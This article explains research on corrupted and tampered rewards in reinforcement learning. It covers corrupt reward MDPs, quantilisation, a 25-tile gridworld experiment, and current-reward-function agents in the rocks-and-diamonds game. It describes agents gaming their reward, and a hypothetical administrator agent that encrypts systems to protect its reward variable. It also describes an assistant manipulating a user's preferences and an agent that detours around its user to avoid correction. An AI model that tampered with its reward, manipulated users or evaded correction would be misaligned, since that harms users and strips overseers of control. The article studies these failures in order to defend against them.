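# Corrupted reward experiments with current-reward-function agents and decoupled feedback

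## How an agent's reward signal can become corrupt

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment and receives a number, the reward, which is meant to measure how well it is doing. Training then shifts its behaviour towards whatever brings in more reward. The method has produced very strong players of chess, Go and StarCraft, where the score is clear. Outside such games, working out the reward can go wrong. A sensor may fail, a scoring program may contain a bug, or the person giving the scores may make mistakes or be influenced by the agent. The reward is corrupt when the number the agent receives differs from the one its designers intended. The agent can then collect a lot of reward while doing its task badly or not at all.

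Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and at several universities have studied the problem in small simulated worlds where an agent can corrupt its own reward. They compare ordinary learners with agents whose design should remove the incentive to do so. Two of these designs began as proofs about ideal agents, and only experiments can show whether they still work when the agent has to learn its behaviour from data.

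### States, actions and values

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step the environment is in some state, such as the positions of a robot and of everything it might tidy up in a house. The agent chooses an action, and a transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward function R(s) assigns a number to each state. Some authors assign the number to each state-action pair instead, which makes little formal difference. The agent's policy specifies which action it takes in each state, or the probability that it takes each action.

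A good policy brings in a high return, meaning the total reward over time. Most algorithms discount later rewards, so that the return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, and researchers call such an agent myopic.

Q-learning is the simplest widely used algorithm for finding a good policy, and many of the experiments use some form of it. The agent keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for every pair of state and action. The entry estimates the return from taking action a in state s and choosing the best available actions from then on. After each step the agent has a new reward r and finds itself in a new state s′, and it updates the entry:

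Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α sets how far one new experience moves the old estimate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but sometimes it takes a random one so that it also gathers experience of actions it currently rates poorly. In worlds too large for a table, a neural network estimates the entries instead.

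The r in this formula is whatever number arrives. Q-learning has no other information about what the designers want.

### The corrupt reward MDP

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, extended the MDP to cover the case where the wrong number arrives. Their corrupt reward MDP, or CRMDP, is a tuple

⟨S, A, 𝓡, T, R, C⟩

in which S is a finite set of states, A a finite set of actions, 𝓡 a finite set of possible rewards between 0 and 1, and T the transition function. R is the true reward function, the one the designers intend. The new element is the corruption function C, which takes a state and a true reward and returns an observed reward. If C_s stands for the corruption function in state s, the agent in that state observes

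C_s(R(s))

and never R(s) itself. Where the channel works properly, C_s returns its input unchanged. The agent typically knows neither R nor C, and its policy can depend only on the states, actions and observed rewards it has met so far. The definition is still in use: *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) places language models in a CRMDP and has them diagnose the corruption from a verified record.

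Everitt and colleagues give the example of a house robot that stands in the shower. The water short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. In their formalism, the corruption function C_shower turns every true reward into 1, while C_s leaves the reward unchanged in every other room s.

As an illustration, suppose that a robot earns a true reward of 0.8 per step for working in the living room and 0 for standing in the shower, but observes a reward of 1 per step in the shower. With γ = 0.9, the observed return from staying in the living room forever is 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8, while the observed return from staying in the shower is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. A Q-learning robot that has tried both places often enough will end up in the shower, because the algorithm correctly finds the best policy for the observed reward, even though that reward is wrong.

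Everitt and colleagues measure the damage as regret, which is the expected true reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for someone who fully knew the environment. They add up rewards without discounting. Over 100 steps, the living-room policy earns 80 units of true reward and the shower policy earns none, so the robot in the shower has a regret of 80, even though it observes a reward of 100. Because the agent does not know which environment it is in, they also consider the worst-case regret over a class of environments. If that class allows every possible reward and corruption function, no agent can do well, so all work on solutions starts by restricting the corruption in some way.

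Regret compares a policy with the best one. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) applies a related test to single policy changes during training. A change counts as reward hacking if it raises the expected return under the observed reward and lowers it under the intended one. Both measures require knowing the true reward. Experimenters know it in a simulation because they wrote it, so they can plot true and observed reward side by side while the agent sees only the observed one. They can also train an oracle agent on the true reward to show what an uncorrupted learner would have achieved. These comparisons are rarely available outside a simulation.

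### Why corruption is worse than noise

Reinforcement learning handles noise fairly well. If a sensor sometimes reads a little high and sometimes a little low, the errors tend to cancel. The average of 100 independent readings has a tenth of the typical error of a single reading, and a small learning rate in Q-learning does much the same averaging. The sensor in the shower, however, reads 1 every time. A thousand visits produce an average of exactly 1, so more data only fixes the estimate more firmly on the wrong value. The observed reward can therefore be a biased estimate of the true reward.

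Another problem is that the agent can influence which states it visits. If a robot wandered through a large house at random, one spot with a falsely high reward would hardly matter, because the robot would spend little time there. A robot that maximises observed reward would go to that spot and stay. If the states where observed reward most exceeds true reward also have the highest observed reward, an optimising agent will seek them out, and it will do so more reliably as it learns.

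This has happened by accident in a computer game. Everitt and colleagues cite a boat-racing agent, trained by Dario Amodei and Jack Clark in 2016, that circled in a small lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly. It scored well but lost every race. Everitt and colleagues decided against limiting such corruption by assuming that observed and true reward never differ by more than a small amount, because all of their examples violate that assumption. In a corrupt state, the observed reward can be close to the maximum when the true reward is zero.

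### Three things an agent may alter

Most simulated environments prevent this kind of interference because the reward reaches the agent through a separate channel that its actions cannot affect. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this the secure feedback assumption in *REALab*. They argue that it will often fail outside the laboratory, where the agent and whatever produces its feedback are parts of the same physical world. They also generalise the CRMDP from rewards to feedback of any kind, and call the result a corrupt feedback MDP.

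The boat agent used a loophole in its designers' scoring rule without interfering with anything. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this reward gaming, and use reward tampering only for behaviour that changes the process behind the reward. They classify tampering by what the agent changes.

An agent may change the rule that determines its reward. In a working system, this rule is a program called the implemented reward function, and an agent that can rewrite the program can raise its reward without working on the task. Everitt and Hutter imagine an automated system administrator that monitors a company's machines. It finds a variable in memory that tracks its reward almost perfectly, and discovers that changing this variable raises the reward far beyond its normal range. It then starts to encrypt the system with its own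 key so that nothing can lower the variable again.

The agent may instead leave the reward rule alone and change the information that goes into it. In their example, an agent glues a picture of the finished task in front of its camera, and the intact rule gives reward for a scene that does not exist.

An agent may also corrupt its reward by changing the people, or the automatic process, supplying the feedback. Kumar and colleagues describe a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. If the assistant encourages a dependence on addictive games, the user's wishes may become easier to predict and satisfy, and the ratings go up. The user gives these ratings sincerely, but Kumar and colleagues consider them corrupt because the true reward follows the preferences the user had before any manipulation. Those preferences are harder to specify than a variable in memory, and the authors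 concede that a precise definition of tampering can be tricky even where intuitions about a particular case are clear.

A CRMDP does not distinguish between these three targets. It represents each as a set of states in which C_s changes the reward the agent observes. The shower example could fit more than one target. A short circuit in the sensor falsifies the information going into the rule, whereas a buffer overflow, which Everitt and colleagues mention as another possible cause, might interfere with the reward program. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because a design that stops an agent from rewriting its reward program may do nothing about a picture placed on the camera.

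### Two designs that work on the incentive

One defence is to isolate or encrypt the reward process. Everitt and Hutter do not expect this to work indefinitely, since a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most such barriers. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) write that whether an agent tampers depends on its capability and its incentive to do so. Isolation and encryption restrict the capability, while current-reward-function agents and decoupled feedback target the incentive, which is whether tampering would help the agent score well on the objective it optimises.

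A current-reward-function agent scores possible futures with its current reward function, so it gains nothing by replacing that function with one that gives higher rewards. An agent with decoupled feedback learns from feedback about a state or action other than its current state or the action it just took, so an action that corrupts the feedback is not necessarily reinforced for doing so.

### Computed and learned policies

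The arguments for both designs concern the policy that is optimal for a stated objective. In the simplest case, one writes down the objective and the transition function, computes the highest-scoring policy, and checks whether that policy tampers. Everitt and Hutter reason this way, mostly about agents that already have a perfect model of their environment. They study incentives because incentives indicate how agents behave in the limit of increasing capability.

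Real agents learn their policies from a finite amount of experience. Everitt and colleagues point out that exact optimal policies are usually infeasible to compute, and they treat them as idealisations of practical algorithms, many of which, such as tabular Q-learning, converge to the optimum in simple settings. But these algorithms converge only in the limit, and training stops long before that. Everitt and Hutter say that an agent's behaviour in practice also depends on the training algorithm, the training data and the random seeds. When Uesato and colleagues define the incentives that a learning algorithm has at convergence, they explicitly set aside exploration and generalisation, two of the main reasons a learned policy can differ from a computed one.

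The robot in the house can behave better or worse than its objective would suggest. An ordinary Q-learning robot that never enters the shower during training learns to clean the living room, and an observer would see no tampering, yet the policy computed for the same objective stands in the shower. The robot behaves well because it has not found the fault, and more exploration could change that. Even a robot whose objective provably gives it no reason to enter the shower may do so because of a random exploratory move, because its value estimates are wrong, or because its neural network has generalized incorrectly from another room.

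For some years there was much more theory than testing, at least for current-reward-function agents. Opryshko and colleagues list papers on the idea from 2011 to 2021 and write that none of them evaluated it in practice. This slightly understates the wider record, because Everitt, Kumar and Hutter reported a small gridworld trial in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a blog post accompanying the theory. They also warned that it might be harder to convert model-free algorithms such as Q-learning into current-reward-function agents, because these algorithms learn values directly instead of planning with a model of the environment.

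A test of either design therefore needs an ordinary learner in the same world, with the same chance to tamper and comparable training. If the ordinary learner never finds the shower, the test reveals very little about a new design that also stays out of it.

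## Ordinary learners and randomised choice on a corrupt gridworld

A Q-learning robot ends up in the shower because it treats every reading as correct. Everitt and colleagues proved that even an agent that allows for faulty readings can do almost as badly as possible. They also proposed a partial remedy, in which the agent chooses at random among the states that look good, and compared it with two ordinary learners on a small grid.

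### Two worlds with the same readings

They began with a no-free-lunch theorem, a type of result showing that no method works well on every possible problem. Suppose the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and the agent may face any combination of true reward function and corruption function. Then every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

The proof pairs every world with a mirror world. If the original world has true reward function R and corruption function C, the mirror world has

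R⁻(s) = 1 − R(s)  and  C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x)

Good states become bad ones, and the new corruption function undoes the swap before it produces a reading. In the mirror world the agent therefore observes

C⁻_s(R⁻(s)) = C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))) = C_s(R(s))

which is exactly what it observes in the original. The transition function is also the same. An agent can respond only to what it has observed, so it behaves the same way in both worlds.

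Let G be the agent's expected true reward over t steps in the original world, and let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could get there. The true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so the agent earns t − G in the mirror world. The policy that was worst in the original is now the best, and it earns t − m. The agent's regret is

M − G in the original world, and

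(t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world.

These add up to M − m whatever the agent does, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more. M − m is the regret of the worst policy in the original world, so we complete the proof by choosing the original world to be the one where M − m is largest.

In the original world, the robot truly earns 0.8 per step in the living room and nothing in the shower. In its mirror world, the living room is truly worth 0.2 and the shower 1. The sensor reads 0.8 in the living room and 1 in the shower in both worlds, so the false reading is in the shower in the original world and in the living room in the mirror world. Over 100 steps, a robot that stays in the shower has a regret of 80 in the original world and 0 in the mirror world, and one that stays in the living room has the reverse. A robot that divides its time equally has a regret of 40 in each world, and no policy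 can keep both regrets below 40.

Everitt and colleagues do not find the theorem surprising, because allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true reward.

### When reward is only evidence

They therefore assumed that corruption is limited. Designers may be able to guarantee that some states are safe, such as those in the laboratory where they built the agent. The remaining states are risky, and at most q of them are corrupt.

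They also made the environment easy. The agent can get from any state to any other, and can stay in any state for as long as it likes. High true rewards are common among the risky states. For every δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of them have a true reward below δ, so at least half have a true reward of 0.5 or more. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks rarely let an agent stay wherever it wants, but failure in such an easy environment is stronger evidence of a problem than failure in a harder one.

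They considered two ideal agents under these assumptions. Both are Bayesian, meaning they start with a probability for each possible world and revise these probabilities as they observe more. The RL agent maximises expected observed reward, as Q-learning does in the limit. The CR (corrupt reward) agent maximises expected true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward.

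Even so, in some classes of easy worlds the worst-case regret of both agents approaches 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of risky states. With 100 risky states, this limit is 0.99 per step out of a possible 1.

To see why, suppose a world has five risky states, A to E, which give readings of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and at most two of the states are corrupt. After visiting them all, the agent settles in E. The same readings could have come from a world in which E is truly worth 0.2 and A is truly worth 1. Only two states are corrupt in that world, and high rewards are still common. The agent stays in E and earns 0.2 per step when it could have earned 1, a regret of 0.8, or 1 − 1/5.

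Distrusting very high readings does not help. If the agent settles in D instead, D's true reward may be 0.2 and A's may again be 1. If it chooses A because A has the lowest reading, all the readings may be correct, which would make A the worst state. Further visits only repeat the readings the agent already has.

The result for the CR agent requires that its initial beliefs lead it to a single favourite state in at least one of the worlds, which nearly all possible beliefs do. It is a worst-case result, so it rules out a guarantee that covers every world in the class but does not show that the agent will usually fail. The agent may consider the harmful world very unlikely, and by definition it does as well as possible on average over its own beliefs. The theorem does not apply if the designers know exactly how observed reward depends on true reward, because they could then define an uncorrupted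 reward function themselves.

Everitt and colleagues recommend decoupled feedback when designers can supply it. They suggest making the agent optimise less strictly when it has only ordinary reward.

### Choosing at random among good states

This idea, called quantilisation, comes from Jessica Taylor's 2016 work. A quantilising agent with threshold δ wanders at random until it has visited every state. It then lists the states with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one uniformly at random, goes there and stays. If the shower is one of twenty such states, the robot has only a one in twenty chance of choosing it.

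To derive a guarantee, suppose that there are N states, all of them risky, and that K of them have readings at or above δ. At most q of these K states are corrupt, and in the worst case their true reward is 0. The others have a true reward of at least δ. The agent's expected true reward per step is therefore at least

δ(1 − q/K)

In an easy environment, K is at least (1 − δ)N. (Corrupt states that read low can reduce this count a little, but the agent cannot then pick them by mistake, and the final bound still holds.) No policy can earn more than 1 per step, so the regret per step is at most

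1 − δ(1 − q/((1 − δ)N))

A high threshold excludes mediocre states but leaves a shorter list, on which a corrupt state counts for more. To find the best compromise, write c for q/N, the largest possible fraction of corrupt states, and x for 1 − δ. The guaranteed true reward becomes

(1 − x)(1 − c/x) = 1 + c − x − c/x

Its derivative with respect to x is c/x² − 1, which is zero when x = √c. The best threshold is therefore δ = 1 − √c, and the regret per step is at most

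1 − (1 − √c)²

If at most one state in a thousand is corrupt, this comes to about 0.06. The RL and CR agents can have a regret close to 1 under the same assumptions.

Randomisation helps because the corrupt states may be the ones an optimising agent prefers, as happened with the boat in the lagoon. If corrupt states were scattered at random, randomising would gain nothing. Everitt and colleagues speculate that quantilisation would have worked in the boat game, where circling scored only about 20 per cent more than a winning strategy. An agent that accepted a score that much lower could choose from many winning policies.

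Many ordinary learners already take some random actions, but randomising over actions does not give the same protection as randomising over states. Suppose one action leads to a good state and ninety-nine lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher reading. A random action then almost always leads to the corrupt state. A quantilising agent randomises over the two states, so it chooses each half the time.

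In most tasks, however, an agent cannot collect reward by standing still. Everitt and colleagues extended quantilisation to these tasks by choosing among policies. A simple random choice would fail because many high-scoring policies may get their reward from the same corrupt state. Their version links each policy to a set of states that supply its reward, and the sets cannot overlap. The agent picks a state at random from all the sets and follows the policy linked to it, so it favours policies that draw on many states. They call the method unsuitable for practical use. It requires estimating the value of every stationary policy, meaning every policy that depends only on the current state. Its guarantee also becomes weak if the agent spends most of its time travelling between rewards.

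### The 2017 experiment

The experiment used the simple version on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. There were one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and every empty tile had a reward of 0.1. The agent could move up, down, left or right, or stay where it was, and walking into a wall gave a reward of 0. It knew its own coordinates. The discount factor was 0.9, and the grid did not reset when the agent reached a goal or the corrupt tile.

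Everitt and colleagues compared three kinds of agent. The Q-learning agent took a random action one time in ten. The softmax Q-learning agent, with a temperature of 2, could choose any action but favoured those with higher estimated values. The quantilising agent had a threshold of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Each agent did 100 runs of a million steps. The table gives the average rewards per step and their standard deviations across runs. This report adds the last column, which is the observed reward minus the true reward.

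| Goal tiles | Agent | Observed reward | True reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q-learning | 0.923 ± 0.0003 | 0.00852 ± 0.00004 | 0.91 |
| 1 | Softmax | 0.671 ± 0.0005 | 0.0347 ± 0.00006 | 0.64 |
| 1 | Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.838 ± 0.15 | 0.378 ± 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 1 | Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.943 ± 0.12 | 0.133 ± 0.27 | 0.81 |
| 1 | Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.979 ± 0.076 | 0.049 ± 0.18 | 0.93 |
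| 2 | Q-learning | 0.921 ± 0.00062 | 0.0309 ± 0.0051 | 0.89 |
| 2 | Softmax | 0.671 ± 0.0004 | 0.0738 ± 0.0005 | 0.60 |
| 2 | Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.934 ± 0.047 | 0.594 ± 0.43 | 0.34 |
| 2 | Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.931 ± 0.046 | 0.621 ± 0.42 | 0.31 |
| 2 | Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.944 ± 0.05 | 0.504 ± 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 4 | Q-learning | 0.924 ± 0.0002 | 0.00919 ± 0.00014 | 0.91 |
| 4 | Softmax | 0.657 ± 0.0004 | 0.111 ± 0.0006 | 0.55 |
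| 4 | Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.918 ± 0.038 | 0.738 ± 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 4 | Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.926 ± 0.044 | 0.666 ± 0.39 | 0.26 |
| 4 | Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.915 ± 0.036 | 0.765 ± 0.32 | 0.15 |

Observed and true reward differ only on the corrupt tile, where they differ by 1, so the last column also gives the fraction of steps on which the agent collected the corrupt reward. Q-learning collected it on about nine steps in ten, as expected of an agent that leaves the tile only when a random action moves it. With one goal tile, Q-learning earned a true reward of 0.0085, while staying on the goal would have earned 0.9. Almost all of the 0.0085 came from empty tiles, since it is one tenth of the fraction of steps spent away from the corrupt tile. Adding more goal tiles made little difference.

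The softmax agent spent less time on the corrupt tile, but it lost much of its observed reward and gained little true reward. Its more frequent random actions mostly took it to empty tiles.

Where Q-learning ends up depends on the grid's layout and the agent's random moves, so it need not fail on every grid. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying on a goal tile forever has an observed return of 9, while walking to a corrupt tile two steps away and staying there has a slightly higher observed return of 9.1. If the corrupt tile is three steps away, the return is only 8.29, so the agent should stay on the goal even by its observed reward. In these experiments, however, the outcome hardly varied, and the standard deviations were very small.

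### Checking the quantilising agent's results

The theoretical guarantee does not cover this grid because high rewards are too rare. With one corrupt tile out of 25, the best threshold is 0.8 and the guarantee limits regret to 0.36 per step. But it requires at least five tiles with a true reward of 0.8 or more, and the grid has one, two or four. It also requires that no more than 12 tiles have a true reward below 0.5, and the grid has between 21 and 24 such tiles. In the conference version of the paper, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that quantilisation may lose much more reward when good states are scarce.

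We can still work out what the agent should earn. Only the goal tiles and the corrupt tile have readings above 0.1, so all three thresholds select the same tiles. With g goal tiles, the agent chooses a goal with probability g/(g + 1), so its expected true reward is 0.9g/(g + 1). This is 0.45 for one goal, 0.60 for two and 0.72 for four. With one goal, even a perfect quantilising agent would have a regret of 0.45, more than the 0.36 that the theorem allows in an easy environment.

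The results for two and four goals fit this calculation. With two goals, the reported true rewards are exactly what would result if 66, 69 and 56 of the 100 runs had ended on a goal tile, against an expected number of about 67. With four goals, the numbers are 82, 74 and 85, against an expected 80. The 56 is somewhat low, but this could be chance. The large standard deviations also fit, because each run earns either about 0.9 per step or almost nothing. Quantilisation improves the average, but an agent that chooses the corrupt tile stays there permanently.

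With one goal, about 50 runs in each set of 100 should have ended on the goal, give or take 5, but the reported true rewards of 0.378, 0.133 and 0.049 correspond to about 42, 15 and 5 runs. Chance cannot explain the last two figures, and the threshold should have had no effect. At a threshold of 0.8, the quantilising agent collected the corrupt reward slightly more often than Q-learning did.

The observed rewards are further evidence that the program may have differed from the agent defined in the paper. At a threshold of 0.2, the agent observed an average reward of 0.838, although every tile on its list has a reading of at least 0.9. It must have spent roughly an eighth of its steps on other tiles, far more than it needed for initial exploration of a 25-tile grid. The program might, for example, have applied the threshold to learned value estimates instead of the tiles' rewards. The threshold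 could then have affected the results, but this is only a guess.

The paper reports the one-goal figures without explaining them. Its conference version prints only the four-goal results and comments that different thresholds performed similarly, which is true for four goals but not for one. The experiment ran in Aslanides's *AIXIjs*, a framework for running reinforcement learning agents in a web browser, whose introductory documentation does not mention the discrepancy either. Because the one-goal figures are unexplained, they are weak evidence about quantilisation, but the Q-learning result does not depend on them.

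Everitt and colleagues tested neither a decoupled agent nor a current-reward-function agent in this experiment, although their paper also proves theorems about decoupled feedback. The corruption was fixed, so the agent could visit the corrupt tile but could not change how rewards worked anywhere. The authors left corruption that an agent can influence as an open question. The experiment is a useful baseline because it shows that ordinary learners fall into the trap, but it provides no evidence about whether either of the two designs still works when the agent has to learn.

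### Finding the corrupt states

Another approach is to identify the corrupt states and ignore their readings. The theorem about the CR agent rules this out in general, because the readings alone may fit several worlds equally well. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) makes it possible by assuming that corruption is spiky. Roughly, this means that true reward changes only gradually between nearby states, while corruption makes a state's reward stand out sharply from those around it. The paper's algorithm marks such states as corrupt, and an ordinary learning algorithm can then take the corruption into account.

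In simple gridworlds, the algorithm could detect the corrupt states, and an agent could then learn the best policy despite the corruption. After successful detection, the agent can optimise fully again, whereas quantilisation leaves some chance of choosing a corrupt state.

However, it depends on a suitable measure of which states are near each other and on true rewards that vary smoothly. The 2017 grid would be difficult because a goal tile reads 0.8 higher than the empty tiles around it and the corrupt tile reads 0.9 higher, so the goals look almost as suspicious as the corruption. Corruption that rose gradually over a large area could also escape detection.

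*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) examines what happens when a language model's own grades determine its reward. The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on tasks that included summarising text. When the model's grades set the reward, the reward rose to nearly 1 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With an external evaluator, both were about 0.20. When the model graded itself but training ignored the grades, it was still overconfident, but its grades did not inflate as they had when they determined the reward. The gap between nearly perfect observed reward and very poor performance is similar to the one that Q-learning produced on the corrupt tile, although the study did not use a corrupt gridworld and tested neither current-reward-function optimisation nor decoupled feedback.

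## Current-reward-function planning in the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld

Everitt and Hutter designed a small game, rocks and diamonds, in which the implemented reward function lies on the board and the agent can change it by stepping there. No agent on the 2017 grid could change the reward rule. They used the game to explain how a current-reward-function agent works and why it should not change the function. Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna later joined the project, and a peer-reviewed journal published Everitt and Hutter's paper with all four as authors.

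### The game

The game resembles Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse. The agent moves around a small grid and can push rocks and diamonds. The designers want it to push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. The board in the paper has one diamond and two rocks.

Two further tiles hold the reward parameters Θ_diamond and Θ_rock. Each is either +1 or −1, and together they make up the implemented reward function. At every time step t the agent observes the reward

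R_t = Θ_diamond · (number of diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock · (number of rocks in the goal area)

When the agent steps on a parameter's tile, that parameter switches to its other value. Another tile represents the user. Stepping on it sets Θ_diamond and Θ_rock to their intended values, +1 and −1, whatever they were before.

In the last version of the paper, from March 2021, the implemented reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds at the start of the game. The user can correct this if the agent passes by. Everitt and Hutter therefore consider the agent well behaved only if it doesn't walk around the user to avoid correction and doesn't step on a parameter tile.

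A standard agent, which maximises the total reward it will observe, has a reason to break the second condition. Suppose all three objects fit into the goal area. The best possible reward per step is 1 under the intended function, with only the diamond in the goal area, and 2 under the mistaken initial function, with only the two rocks there. If both parameters are +1, the best possible reward is 3, with all three objects there. The agent can reach this setting from the initial one by stepping once on the Θ_diamond tile or, if it has already passed the user, by stepping once on the Θ_rock tile. The detour takes a few steps, but the additional reward arrives at every later step, so in a long enough episode the optimal standard agent sets both parameters to +1 and collects everything. Under the intended function, the result is worth 1 − 2 = −1 per step, which is worse than leaving the goal area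 empty.

### Scoring the future with the present function

Let Θ_k stand for the two parameter values at time k, and R(S_t; Θ_k) for the reward that these values assign to the state at time t. At time k, in an episode that ends at time m, a standard agent chooses its policy to maximise the expected value of

R(S_{k+1}; Θ_{k+1}) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_{k+2}) + … + R(S_m; Θ_m)

A current-reward-function agent maximises the expected value of

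R(S_{k+1}; Θ_k) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_k) + … + R(S_m; Θ_k)

The two agents' objectives differ only in the index on Θ. The standard agent scores each future state with the reward function that will apply when it reaches that state, while the current-reward-function agent scores all future states with the function that applies now. To do this, it simulates the states a policy would lead to and adds up the rewards the current function gives them. It takes the first action of the best policy it finds, then plans again at the next time step with whatever reward function is then on the board.

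The principle predates the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld. Everitt and Hutter think Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem it addresses, when he designed Gödel machines, hypothetical programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the reward function. He solved it by having the program evaluate simulated futures with its current reward function. In 2011, Daniel Dewey described agents that apply a utility function of their own to possible futures instead of adding up the rewards they expect to receive. The same year, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring analysed what several kinds of ideal agent would do if they could modify themselves. In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed defining an agent's utility function on its learned model of the environment. Everitt called the principle simulation optimisation in his 2018 doctoral thesis, before he and Hutter settled on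 current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function.

### A ten-step example

A numerical example shows the effect of the changed index. Suppose an episode lasts ten steps, and the user has already corrected the reward function so that a diamond counts +1 and a rock −1. The agent considers two plans. In the honest plan, it pushes the diamond straight to the goal, where it stays from step 4 onwards. In the tampering plan, it first steps on the Θ_rock tile. This delays the diamond until step 6, but the agent can then add a rock, which reaches the goal at step 8.

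| Plan | Diamond in the goal | Rock in the goal | Observed reward | Score under the current function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Steps 4–10 | Never | 7 | 7 |
| Tampering | Steps 6–10 | Steps 8–10 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 − 3 = 2 |

The standard agent tampers because it values tampering at 8 and not tampering at 7. The current-reward-function agent values tampering at only 2, so it does not tamper. It can predict that the rock would bring in reward after the change, but this does not affect its choice because the function it uses for scoring still counts a rock as −1.

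The two agents differ more in longer episodes. In an episode of n steps, where n is at least 8, the honest plan earns n − 3. The tampering plan yields an observed reward of (n − 5) + (n − 7) = 2n − 12, but the current-reward-function agent always scores it at (n − 5) − (n − 7) = 2. At nine steps, the standard agent is indifferent because both plans give it 6. At 100 steps, it observes a reward of 188 from tampering and 97 from honest work.

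The example starts after the user's correction because a current-reward-function agent optimises its present reward function even if that function is wrong. With the mistaken initial function, the agent would try to deliver rocks, and its objective would give it no indication that the function needs correcting.

### The path that disappears

Everitt and Hutter make the same argument without numbers, using causal influence diagrams. These diagrams have a node for each quantity and an arrow for each direct influence. An agent can affect only what is downstream of its actions, and it can benefit only from changing what is upstream of its rewards. It can therefore have a reason to influence a quantity only if that quantity lies on a path of arrows from an action to a reward.

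In a short episode with states S₁ to S₃, actions A₁ and A₂, and rewards R₁ to R₃, the paths from the standard agent's first action include these:

A₁ → S₂ → R₂

A₁ → S₂ → S₃ → R₃

A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

The first two run through the state of the board and represent the agent earning reward by moving diamonds or rocks. The third runs through the reward parameters and represents tampering.

For a current-reward-function agent at time 1, the reward at time 2 is R(S₂; Θ₁). This reward no longer depends on Θ₂, which removes the arrow from Θ₂ to R₂ and therefore the third path. The agent would still benefit if Θ₁ assigned higher rewards, but Θ₁ is fixed before the agent acts, so no path leads from the agent's action to Θ₁.

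A path in the diagram shows only that an incentive to tamper is possible. If the implemented function already gave every state the maximum reward, a standard agent would gain nothing by changing it, although the third path would still exist. In the ten-step example, the path exists whatever the episode length, but tampering is worthwhile only if the episode has more than nine steps. The absence of a path rules out the incentive whatever the numerical values are, which makes the diagrams useful for a safety argument as long as they represent the system accurately.

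### When the function may change later

A longer path to the parameters remains:

A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R(S₃; Θ₁)

The agent will act on Θ₂ at time 2, so its objective can differ from one step to the next. If the agent can influence Θ₂ at time 1, it can influence its later actions, which affect the reward it is maximising at time 1. Everitt and Hutter describe an agent that spends several steps pushing rocks into the goal area, then removes them to make room for diamonds after its reward function changes. This self-contradictory behaviour is called time-inconsistency.

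An agent can deal with time-inconsistency (TI) in two ways. The last version of the paper calls the two designs TI-considering and TI-ignoring agents. Earlier versions call them TI-aware and TI-unaware, and Everitt's thesis calls them corruption aware and corruption unaware.

A TI-considering agent accounts for the fact that its later actions will follow whatever reward function it has at the time. It plans backwards from the last step. For every possible state and setting of the function's parameters, it works out which action it would choose at that step, then uses the result to find the best action one step earlier, and repeats this until it reaches the present. An agent that plans this way has a reason to preserve its current reward function, since it will then keep pursuing the same goals. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would tend to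 protect their goals for this reason.

A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will control all its later actions and always optimise the current reward function. This assumption is false if the function changes, but it removes the influence of Θ₂ on A₂ from the agent's calculation, so no path through Θ₂ is left. The trick comes from Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's 2016 work on safely interruptible agents.

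To see the difference, suppose the mistaken initial reward function is still in force, with rocks at +1 and diamonds at −1, and the episode again has ten steps. The direct route to a rock crosses the user tile. An agent that took this route and kept pushing the rock would have it in the goal from step 4. Going around the user delays this until step 6. If the user corrects the function, the agent will switch to the diamond and deliver it by step 5.

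The TI-considering agent predicts that crossing the user tile on the direct route will correct its reward function, and that its later selves will then leave a diamond in the goal for six steps. Its current function scores that at −6. The detour avoids the user and leaves a rock in the goal for five steps, which scores 5, so the agent takes the detour. The TI-ignoring agent expects a rock in the goal for seven steps on the direct route and five on the detour, so it takes the direct route. When it crosses the user tile, its reward function changes and it delivers the diamond. Under the intended function, this outcome scores 6 and the detour scores −5.

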